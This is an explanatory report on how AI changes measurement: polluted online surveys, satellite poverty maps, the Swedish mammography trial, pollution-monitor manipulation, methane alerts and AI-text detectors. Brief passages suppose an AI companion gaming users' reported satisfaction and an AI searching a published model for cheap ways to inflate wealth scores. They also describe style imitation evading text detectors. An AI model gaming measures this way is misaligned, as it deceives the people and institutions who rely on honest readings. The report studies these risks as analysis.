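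People who get help from AI may be a bigger problem for interviews than AI agents are. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of people on Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) tracked copying and pasting on a page with an open question, and 45% of their Prolific participants did one or both. Many may have had innocent reasons, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who only get help from AI. AI has expanded measurement most for open questions, which are also the ones people have most reason to let AI answer for them.

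### Better tests and better samples

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that this is hard in science because researchers publish their methods so that others can repeat them, and the makers of agents can learn from every published test what to avoid. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect researchers to turn to physical evidence of a person, such as video or eye tracking, which is harder to fake. But stricter identity checks increase surveillance and are likely to deter undocumented workers, political minorities and others whom online surveys had made easier to reach.

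Another defence is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. In address-based sampling, researchers draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there. This keeps AI agents from signing themselves up and prevents anyone from filling the sample with invented people, but an invited person can still ask a chatbot to answer. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the threat is much smaller when researchers identify people in advance and almost nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. Two long-running American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, have used face-to-face interviews.

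These methods cost much more than an online panel, and falling response rates make them harder to carry out. AI has made it cheap to ask questions and code the answers, but it may be raising the cost of finding a real person and confirming that they are the one answering. Some of the savings could pay for better samples. For instance, an AI interviewer could talk to people at randomly chosen addresses, and a human could visit some of them to check who had answered.

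### Reported satisfaction and a good life

Even honest answers from a perfect sample may not show whether people's lives are going well, as Christiano warned. Interviews are still an improvement on ratings. Two people may both rate their lives at seven out of ten, one because life is good and the other because years of illness have lowered their expectations. A few follow-up questions might reveal this difference, which is lost in the ratings.

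To turn those conversations into a measure, someone still has to decide what counts. Psychologists distinguish a happy life from a meaningful one and from one rich in experience, as *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* does. (The study also excluded 69 of 509 online respondents who failed a simple typing check, though the check could not show whether they were careless people or AI.) As with the school reform, better measurement cannot settle how much weight to give happiness and meaning.

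These studies also did not test what happens when someone benefits from better results. If a company rewarded its AI companion for how satisfied users sound in interviews, then like the AI tutor trained on pupils' conversations, the companion might just get better at making them sound satisfied. A hand-coded sample would not reveal this, because it would only confirm that the model had coded the users' words correctly. Researchers would need a held-out measure that does not depend on how people talk, such as whether users see their friends more often.

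## Satellite measurement of poverty and economic activity

Satellite images do not depend on how people talk, and they cover every inhabited place, including many that no survey team has visited for years. If AI could turn these images into reliable estimates of wealth, governments and charities could find the poorest places and learn whether their programmes help, at almost no cost per household. The gain would be largest in Africa, where surveys are scarce.

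### From household surveys to a map

Models that estimate poverty from satellite images are trained on household surveys. For Africa, the data usually come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the US government funded from 1984. Its interviewers visit small clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and record what each household owns. The International Wealth Index converts the answers into a score from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them, including a car, a television and a flush toilet. The model learns to predict the average score in each cluster.

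Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, used about 70,000 of these clusters in 38 countries, from surveys between roughly 1990 and 2020. For each cluster, they collected a series of daytime and night-time light images covering a square 6.72 km wide. They trained a neural network to predict the wealth score from the images, then tested it on clusters whose images did not overlap with any in the training set. Because the model can estimate wealth wherever there are images, they used it to map wealth in every populated part of Africa for 2021, including places that had not been surveyed.

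Earlier work often relied on night lights alone, because brighter places tend to have larger economies. But lights reveal little about the very poor. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning* (Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro, 2021) reports that more than 99% of the pixels covering Madagascar were completely dark between 1992 and 2008.

### What half the variation is good for

Researchers have tried to measure more than wealth from satellite images. For *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) ran 115 standardised experiments on social and natural variables. On average, the images predicted about half the variation in measurements from the ground. Social variables were about as easy to measure as natural ones. For example, the R² was 0.55 for both female literacy and bird diversity.

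R² compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (variance of the model's errors) / (variance of the true values).

Suppose villages' wealth scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 35 and a standard deviation of 20, and a model predicts them with an R² of 0.5. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 × √0.5, or about 14 points, which is 71% of the error from guessing 35 for every village. If the model predicts a score of 35 for a village, the true score has a 90% chance of lying between about 12 and 58, which is too wide a range for deciding whether the village should get aid.

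The same model is much better at comparisons. It would correctly pick the poorer of two random villages 75% of the time. Regional averages can be more accurate still. If the errors in different villages are unrelated, the error in the average of 100 villages falls from 14 points to 1.4. But if errors within a region tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to about 6. A model that explains half the variation is therefore accurate enough to rank regions for a closer look, provided it does not misjudge whole regions at once.

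The literacy result needs careful interpretation because satellite images can't show whether a woman can read. The model presumably relies on features that tend to accompany literacy, such as roads and dense building. These features are adequate for mapping where literacy is low. But a campaign that taught thousands of women to read would not change the landscape, and a new road might raise the estimate even if nobody had learned to read. Images therefore seem to expand the range of outcomes people can map more than the range of programmes they can evaluate.

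### Towns, countryside and the pull toward the average

Models misjudge whole types of place. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) compared predictions with survey data in ten countries. Across a whole country, the predicted and true rankings of places matched fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation fell as low as 0.40 among rural places alone and 0.51 among urban places alone. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from telling towns from countryside, since towns are richer on average. For an aid programme run only in rural areas, the map would be much less useful than its national accuracy suggests.

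In all ten countries, the models overestimated wealth in rural places and underestimated it in urban ones. Aiken and colleagues suggest that this may simply be a pull toward the average. A model trained to minimize squared error makes less extreme predictions when images give incomplete information about wealth. In the village example with an R² of 0.5, predictions are on average half as far from the mean of 35 as the true scores are, so villages with a true score of 15 get an average prediction of 25. About 16% of villages score below 15, but the map would show only 8%.

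In Kenya and Mexico, the map ranked rural areas as too wealthy, so a programme for the poorest places would have sent them too little. In Nigeria and the Philippines, it ranked them as too poor, so the urban poor would have received too little. Aiken and colleagues found that shifting the urban and rural predictions to match survey averages helped in some countries, but this correction requires a reliable record of which places are urban. These errors already have practical consequences, because Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used satellite maps to decide where social assistance goes.

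### When to trust the map and when to send a surveyor

Pettersson and colleagues built a model with an R² of 0.75, close to the best of eight recent papers, which report between 0.56 and 0.76. It predicts a score for each neighbourhood and a range to show how wrong that score could be. They checked the ranges against surveyed neighbourhoods kept out of training, then widened them all by the amount needed for 90% to contain the true score. This technique, called conformal prediction, works with any model, provided that the new neighbourhoods resemble those used for the check.

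The median range was 28.7 points wide. Around an average neighbourhood, a range that wide would run from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of surveyed neighbourhoods fall within it. With a poverty line at 20, using only the single best estimate would wrongly place 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of non-poor neighbourhoods below it.

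Pettersson and colleagues therefore classify a neighbourhood only if the whole range lies on one side of the poverty line. They adjust the ranges separately for poor and non-poor neighbourhoods so that each kind of error stays at 5%. Under these rules, the method could classify 69% of neighbourhoods. To allocate aid, they propose surveying the neighbourhoods left unclassified. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than giving to everyone or surveying everyone first.

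How much the map helps depends on what a survey costs compared with the aid. Suppose a country has 1,000 neighbourhoods, of which 250 are eligible, and surveying one costs 100. The map classifies 500 as ineligible with high confidence, but 12 of them are eligible. It classifies another 100 as eligible with high confidence, but 10 of them are not. Surveyors visit the other 400 and find 148 eligible. The table shows how much each eligible neighbourhood on the resulting list would receive.

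| Strategy | Budget of 100,000 | Budget of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Give to all 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Survey all 1,000 first | 0 | 3,600 |
| Use the map, survey the unclear cases | 242 | 3,871 |

The small budget, which Pettersson and colleagues simulated, equals the cost of surveying everyone. A full survey would therefore use up all the money, and the map more than doubles what the poor receive. With ten times the money, the map increases what they receive by less than 8% and still leaves out 12 poor neighbourhoods, so a government might reasonably prefer a full survey.

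### A cash programme in Kenya

A map of poverty at one moment can guide where aid goes, but evaluating aid requires measuring change. Huang and colleagues tested whether satellite images could do this for a programme that others had already evaluated by survey. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each, about 75% of a household's yearly spending, to poor households in 328 randomly chosen Kenyan villages, while 325 other villages served as the control group. Only households with thatched roofs were eligible, because thatch is a simple sign of poverty.

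Huang and colleagues trained a model to outline every building in images taken after the programme. Each $1,000 transfer increased the area of a household's buildings by 7.9 square metres on average, but they found no effect on night lights. To convert the extra building area into wealth, they used the control households to estimate how building area rises with wealth (an Engel curve). Their figures imply about $54 of wealth for each extra square metre, which gives a gain of $425 (in dollars adjusted for local prices), compared with $556 in the field survey.

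The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate from images was much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval, $61 to $788, was about five times as wide as the survey's, $485 to $626. Matching the survey's precision would take a trial roughly 27 times as large. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method costs $0.006 per household, against $18 to $300 for a survey, so the extra images would be very cheap, but the extra $1,000 transfers would be expensive. The Engel curve also came from a household survey, although Huang and colleagues note that an existing survey could have supplied it.

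When Huang and colleagues instead measured the area under tin roofs, which are better than thatch, they estimated a gain about twice as large as the survey's. They argue that because only households with thatched roofs were eligible, recipients may have replaced the thatch partly to show the charity that they had spent the money well. Roofs then improved more than wealth did. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though the programme paid nobody for a better roof. The researchers could drop roofs from the measure because they knew which feature of the image they were using, which would not be possible with a model that draws on every pixel at once.

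### Tracking change over time

The wealth maps make much larger comparisons possible. *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (Daoud, Conlin and Jerzak, 2026) used them to compare projects across 9,899 African neighbourhoods between 2002 and 2013. Surveys alone could not have supported this, because they rarely return to the same neighbourhood. Because projects are not placed at random, the study used earlier satellite images and economic and political data to compare places that had been about equally likely to get one. On average, both funders' projects raised the wealth index, Chinese projects by more. The largest gains came from Chinese emergency response projects (15 points) and World Bank trade and tourism projects (12 points). The effects were smaller when the study compared each neighbourhood with itself over time, though Chinese projects still appeared to help.

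The wealth index may be biased towards Chinese projects. According to Daoud and colleagues, China concentrates on roads, railways, ports and power plants, whereas the World Bank spends much of its money on areas such as health and education. A model that has learned to associate infrastructure with wealth may rate a neighbourhood as richer because it has a new road, before anyone there has earned more. Huang and colleagues warn of this problem and say that evaluators of a road programme should exclude its roads from the measure. That is hard to do when a neural network computes the wealth score from the whole image.

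Changes in wealth are also harder to measure than levels, because most places change slowly. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the errors in a wealth map and 5 points for true changes over three years. If the errors at the two dates are unrelated, the error in the measured change is 14 points, nearly three times the typical change. If the errors are mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.9, the error in the measured change falls to 4.5 points, still about as large as the typical change. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026), which follows similar projects in three-year steps, explains that comparing each place with itself removes the stable part of the error. The remaining error makes estimates less precise and tends to shrink them.

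Averaging over thousands of places reduces random noise but doesn't correct the shrinkage in the predictions. If predictions move only three-quarters as much as true wealth, a real gain of 4 points will look like 3, however many neighbourhoods a study includes. A study could easily find no effect from a small programme that works.

### When people know what the algorithm rewards

The Kenyan families changed their roofs without any promise of more money, but people have a stronger reason to change what a measure records when eligibility depends on it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) collects earlier examples. In Indonesia, people under-reported owning flat-screen televisions by 16% after a census began asking about them. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for social programmes, and the resulting manipulation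 was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

The same researchers then studied the problem in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). Their app recorded how people used their phones, much as lending apps in Kenya do to set credit limits. In some weeks it offered users up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from this behaviour that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants were told only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out what each call or text would earn them.

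To design a formula that people could not easily game, the researchers first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time and estimated how hard each was to fake. In their model, a person changes a behaviour by

(payment per action) / (cost of faking it).

The ordinary formula for income paid people 0.625 cents for each call they made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. The estimated costs of changing these behaviors were 0.480 for calls and 0.035 for texts. The model therefore predicts that people would make about one extra call a week but send 11 fewer texts, which makes texts a poor sign of income once people know the formula. The robust formula cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted drop to about three texts. It also stopped counting texts received and started counting evening texts, which are harder to fake.

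Across all the characteristics the app estimated, publishing the ordinary formulas raised the typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64 per payment. When the robust formulas were published instead, the error was $4.13, or 9.3% higher than when the ordinary formulas were secret, so the robust design avoided more than half of the increase. However, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with, and for the income formula alone, the robust version's advantage could be due to chance.

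Keeping the formula secret worked in the experiment because people who did not know it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Secrecy is less dependable when someone has time to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rules and took $30,000 in a day. The other common defence is to retrain the model whenever behaviour changes. In their simulations, about four rounds of retraining did nearly as well as the robust formula, but further rounds made things worse. Accuracy in predicting intelligence eventually fell below what it had been before any retraining.

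The robust formula also depends on faking staying roughly as hard as it was. In the model, if software halved the effort of managing one's texts, people would respond twice as much to any payment for them. Someone would have to keep measuring this effort as AI tools made more behaviours easy to fake.

Satellite maps are probably harder to game than phone records. One family cannot do much to change the wealth score of a square 6.72 km wide, and it would share any reward with its neighbours. Governments and contractors are more likely to manipulate the maps. If a donor paid them for raising the score, they could look for the cheapest visible changes that might raise it, such as putting a tin roof on an empty building. An AI system with access to the published model could search for these changes directly. The Nairobi experiment does not show how well a satellite map would resist this kind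 of manipulation.

### The surveys behind the maps

All of these checks need recent surveys, and in early 2025 the US government stopped paying for the largest source of them, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that it cancelled a $236.8 million contract that was to run from 2024 to 2029. *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a committee of the British parliament, estimates that this affected about 60 planned surveys, including those already in progress in 25 countries. Satellites could not have replaced much of what was lost. For 86 countries, the DHS was the only source for annual estimates of child or adult mortality.

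The programme survived on a smaller scale. The Gates Foundation's grant record *ICF Incorporated, L.L.C* (2025) shows $39.4 million over 35 months for the contractor that runs the surveys, and Bloomberg Philanthropies gave another $4 million. The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) announced in January that new surveys were under way and that the data remained free. But according to Abdel Ghany, the emergency money pays to complete surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries and runs out in June 2028. Research on survey methods and support for national statisticians have stopped. As of August 2026 the programme was still looking for donors, and a United Nations task force reportedly planned to publish proposals for a long-term solution in March 2027.

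Daoud and colleagues cite the threat to the DHS as a reason to develop other ways of measuring living conditions. Yet their wealth maps come from a model trained on DHS data. If the surveys stopped, the model would still produce maps that looked as precise as before. If tin roofs then became cheap enough for nearly everyone, a model trained when they were a sign of comfort would show poverty falling, and its 90% ranges would contain the truth less and less often. Only new surveys would reveal this, which is why Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region where the map will be used.

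The check can be smaller than the surveys it replaces. Visiting 500 randomly chosen neighbourhoods would show, to within about 3 percentage points, how often the 90% ranges still contain the true value. The DHS surveys that Aiken and colleagues used each covered 1,000 to 5,000 clusters. The same 500 visits could also correct the map's average, much as hand-coded answers correct a model's coding of interviews. AI can therefore make each survey much more useful, but someone has to keep paying for surveys even in years when the map appears to be working.

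## Automated sensing in cancer screening and pollution control

Cancer screening shows how well AI can measure something when nobody is trying to fool it. A tumour does not react to the software that examines it, whereas people can game a satellite map of wealth. Pollution control is a harder test because cities and factories can face penalties when a monitor records dirty air.

### A breast-screening trial in Sweden

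In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which AI software sent each woman's images to either one radiologist or two and helped them find signs of cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

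| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms, per 1,000 women without cancer | 15 | 15 |

The rise in the share of cancers found was statistically significant. False alarms matter just as much, because any screening service can find more cancers by calling back more women for tests. Here the radiologists found more cancers with less work and without an increase in false alarms.

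### How follow-up reveals missed cancers

The images alone cannot show what share of cancers the radiologists found, because nobody yet knows which ones they missed. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. These diagnoses provide ground truth because they do not depend on how anyone read the original image. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and doctors diagnosed another 1.55 later, so the radiologists had found 80.5% of the total.

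Follow-up also misses tumours that grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, so they count as neither found nor missed. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Taken at face value, this means that most of the extra cancers would either have been found at the next screening or never have caused harm. Finding them raises the share of cancers found at screening even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share would still have risen from 74% to 78%. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel nevertheless sees a real benefit, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

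A fall in interval cancers would be more direct evidence, but the fall in this trial could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which was enough to pass the trial's main test of ruling out a 20% increase. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of 12%.

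The result also came nearly five years after the first woman joined. A hospital that buys newer software today can't wait that long to find out whether it works as well as the older software. But the hospital can run the new software on old images from women whose later diagnoses it already knows, and it can use the same follow-up data to check many later versions.

Breast screening has unusually favourable conditions for accurate measurement. The woman, the radiologist and the hospital all want the reading to be right, and a suspicious image leads straight to further tests. If a health service paid clinics for each cancer they found, the clinics would have a reason to look for harmless ones, and the share found at screening would become a worse guide to women's health.

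### Automatic air monitors in China

Until the mid-2010s, China's central government relied on city officials to report their own cities' air pollution. It then introduced monitors that reported automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used this change to estimate how inaccurate the earlier reports had been.

They searched news reports for the date on which each of 123 cities automated its monitoring, which gave them dates for 654 stations. They then compared the reported level of PM10, meaning particles up to 10 micrometres across, just before and just after each date. The air itself has no reason to become dirtier on the day a city changes its equipment, so a sudden jump in the figures reveals an error in the old ones. (Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.)

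Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automated monitoring began and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average increase across cities as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the level reported after automation. At that rate, a city whose new monitors showed a level of 100 had previously reported about 70.

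The estimated jumps in readings varied a good deal between cities. If the new instruments read higher than the old ones only for technical reasons, the jump should have been similar nearly everywhere. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of the cities and statistically significant in 33, which suggests that manipulation was widespread but not universal. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. Some had probably gone without protection because the official figures made the air look safer than it was.

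The improvement came from taking local officials out of the reporting and did not require AI. Forethought's proposed auditors would do something similar for institutions whose records are too complicated for a simple sensor.

### Cleaner air one day in six

Even an accurate monitor can mislead if people know when it will be running. In the United States, many stations that measure particle pollution take a sample only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the sampling calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to study pollution on the other five days.

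The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. No natural cycle follows the six-day monitoring schedule, which a government agency sets. The gap also disappeared when a station closed, and Zou found none around stations that sampled every day.

The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit and was almost zero after a spell of good air. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. This suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts, although Zou doubts that such coordination explains the whole gap.

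A 7% gap can change whether a county meets the pollution limit. For most of the period, the limit for the average level of fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. A county that averaged 15.8 on unmonitored days and 7% less on monitored days would record 14.7 and pass, even though its true average of 15.6 was over the limit.

Sampling on random days would make this kind of timing much harder. The EPA settled for a fixed calendar because a random one would have cost more to administer. Daily sampling would have cost about $41,000 a year per station instead of $21,000, or roughly $12 million more a year for the 600 or so stations on the six-day schedule. Newer monitors can run continuously without anyone collecting filters by hand, but Zou estimated that at the current pace the fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

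The satellite worked as a held-out measure, since no county's penalties depended on it. It passed over at about 10:30 each morning, so if the EPA had started to fine counties based on its images, factories could have put off their dirtiest work until the afternoon. Zou cites earlier research on polluters that increase their emissions after sunset, so this is a realistic concern.

### Control of the instrument

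Continuous monitoring helps only while the monitor stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for American monitors that stopped working when pollution was likely to be high. Local governments issue pollution alerts based on their own forecasts, so they know in advance when a monitor is likely to record bad air. Mu and colleagues found that one monitor in Jersey City, which had come under suspicion after a shutdown during a notorious traffic jam in 2013, collected 33% fewer samples on alert days.

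Mu and colleagues then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country, with a statistical correction for the false alarms that so many tests produce. They found clusters of monitors that followed a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. AI could make this kind of check routine, because it needs only existing records. Mu and colleagues also considered filling in the missing readings with data from satellites or nearby stations, which would leave less to gain from switching a monitor off.

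China's automatic monitors have a different weakness. Private firms operate and maintain them, and a city can award other contracts to the firm that runs its monitors. Air pollution drops noticeably around the time a city signs such a contract, even though the rules for assigning firms to cities seem well designed. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that assignments are unrelated to a city's economy or environment, and that no firm runs stations in its home city. Career incentives seem to play a part, since the study found an effect on these contracts among officials still eligible for promotion but not among those aged 58 or older. A city that awards such contracts is in a similar position to a factory that pays its own pollution auditor, an arrangement that researchers have tested experimentally in India.

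### Methane alerts and the people who receive them

Satellites are much harder for a local official to influence, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses them to look for large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Its Methane Alert and Response System starts with satellites that scan wide areas for high concentrations. Other satellites take images with pixels about 30 metres across, which are detailed enough to trace a plume to a single facility. An AI model searches every new image for possible plumes, and at least two experts check each one it finds. Analysts then identify the likely operator and email the government, usually one to seven days after the satellite detected the leak.

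The Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellite data to alert governments to methane plumes, is by most standards a success for automated measurement. It has detected over 10,000 plumes from oil and gas sites and alerted governments to more than 5,000 events they could act on, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency's 2026 guidance on how to answer the alerts. The system can still miss plumes, because methane is harder to detect offshore, at high latitudes, and over mountains, snow or cloud.

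Few governments reply to methane alerts. UNEP (2026) put the response rate at 13% in June. This was an improvement, as Oil Review Middle East's *More action on methane emissions needed* had reported a tenfold increase over the previous year. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) explains that the rate is based on sources of methane, so a site that sets off 20 alerts counts once. A response means only that someone investigated and sent information back, not that anyone repaired the leak.

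UNEP confirms repairs separately, and by November 2026 it had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries (Sustainability Online, *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate*, 2026). Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,500 sources behind the alerts in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, so confirmed repairs cover about 3% of them. The true share repaired may be higher, because operators can fix a leak without telling anyone.

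Repairing a few leaks can still cut methane emissions substantially. UNEP says that one alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak in Algeria, with a short-term climate effect equal to taking half a million cars off the road each year. The five sources added to the list between June and November account for 125,000 tonnes of methane.

Whether anyone in particular is responsible for an alert seems to matter more than information or repair costs in explaining the remaining leaks. In countries that have named an official to receive alerts, nearly a third of sources get a response, and the rate is close to 100% in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen. The rate is 2% in the 14 countries that have received alerts without naming anyone. Lack of information cannot explain most of the remaining leaks, and the cost of repair often can't either. UNEP describes many of the fixes as simple and available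 at little or no cost, and an operator that stops a leak has more gas to sell.

Naming an official may not cause all of this difference, because governments that already wanted to act were probably quicker to name one. UNEP also warns that a low rate can reflect technical obstacles as well as indifference. The IEA recommends that governments give these officials the legal power to make operators respond and carry out repairs. Governments can also drop methane policies. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports that in October 2026 the EPA announced it would propose ending its Super Emitter Program, a Biden-era policy aimed at large methane leaks.

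A faster or more sensitive detector would do little for a country that answers 2% of its alerts. If the detector found twice as many leaks and the response rate stayed the same, 98% would still go unanswered. In terms of the two cost curves, checking now costs much less than it is worth, but the outcome has barely changed.

### The same monitors with and without a market

An experiment in the Indian city of Surat separated the effect of measuring pollution from the effect of giving plants a reason to act on the measurements. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan (2025) studied 317 industrial plants, all required to install continuous monitors for particles from their chimneys. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new pollution market. The rest stayed under the existing rules, which limited the concentration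 of particles and relied on inspections and penalties.

Plants in the market had to hold a permit for every kilogram they emitted, and the regulator limited the total number of permits. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits, and one that could not could buy more. Plants that ended up with too few permits lost money from a deposit. Each kilogram the monitor recorded therefore had a price, whereas under the old rules a plant gained nothing by cutting emissions further below the limit.

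Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than plants outside it, and they held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. Since both groups had monitors, the monitors alone cannot explain the difference. But the market could hardly have worked without them, because an inspector who visits a few times a year cannot measure how many kilograms a plant emits over the whole year.

Attaching money to the reading also gives plants more reason to falsify it. A plant in the market can save money by cleaning its smoke or by making the monitor miss some of it, and a higher permit price increases the savings from both. A regulator who wants people to act on a measurement therefore has to spend more on protecting it, for example by sending inspectors with their own instruments on days the plant can't predict.

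## Detecting machine-written text and fraudulent papers

AI can write an essay or a scientific paper in minutes, and some people who submit work to schools, journals and conferences gain by hiding how they produced it. Several companies sell detectors meant to tell AI writing from human writing. The best detectors are very accurate on undisguised text but much less reliable on text that someone has tried to disguise. Even a perfect detector could not show whether a paper's data are real.

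### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each text a score, usually from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the text is more likely to be machine-written. GPTZero, one of the leading products, measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text. Its main rivals, Pangram and Originality.ai, use models trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

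Whoever uses the detector picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that get flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts that don't. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports tests in which moving Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false positive rate from 0.1% to zero but raised the share of Gemini's texts it missed from 1.4% to 3.8%. A school that fears accusing an innocent pupil would choose a high threshold, while a shopping site that wants to remove fake reviews might prefer a low one.

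How much to trust a flag also depends on how common machine-written text is. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions and uses a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 5%.

| | If 20% are machine-written | If 1% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written submissions | 2,000 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 1,900 | 95 |
| Human-written submissions | 8,000 | 9,900 |
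| Flagged wrongly | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 66% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but when cheating is rare, a third of the people it flags are innocent. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), a careful post by someone who runs an online community for romance readers, overlooks this effect. It takes Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. With that false positive rate, if 1% of texts were machine-written and the detector missed 5% of them, about one flag in 100 would be wrong.

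### Text that nobody has disguised

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four AI models each write 1,992 matching texts, then ran everything through three commercial detectors and an older open-source detector, RoBERTa. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed 1–3% of the AI texts, depending on the model. GPTZero missed a similar share but flagged 0.7% of the human texts. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human texts but missed up to 37% of the AI texts. RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human texts.

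Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution can compare detectors fairly by deciding what false positive rate it will accept, then measuring how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the AI texts. GPTZero could meet that limit only by flagging nothing, because its false positive rate stayed at 0.7% at every threshold they tried between 0.1 and 0.9.

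The AI models in that study are now old. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a simple request, such as a short story about a lost dog, the detectors missed at most 2 of 297 texts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 recent AI texts. Language models' ordinary writing has therefore not become harder to detect as the models have improved, although many people expected it to.

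(Finding no errors in 495 passages does not prove that there are none to find. A true false positive rate of 0.6% would still produce a clean result about one time in 20.)

### Imitation, humanizers and editing

Epoch AI also gave each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style, which required no special software. Pangram now missed 10% of the texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with miss rates of 24–29%, and Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations.

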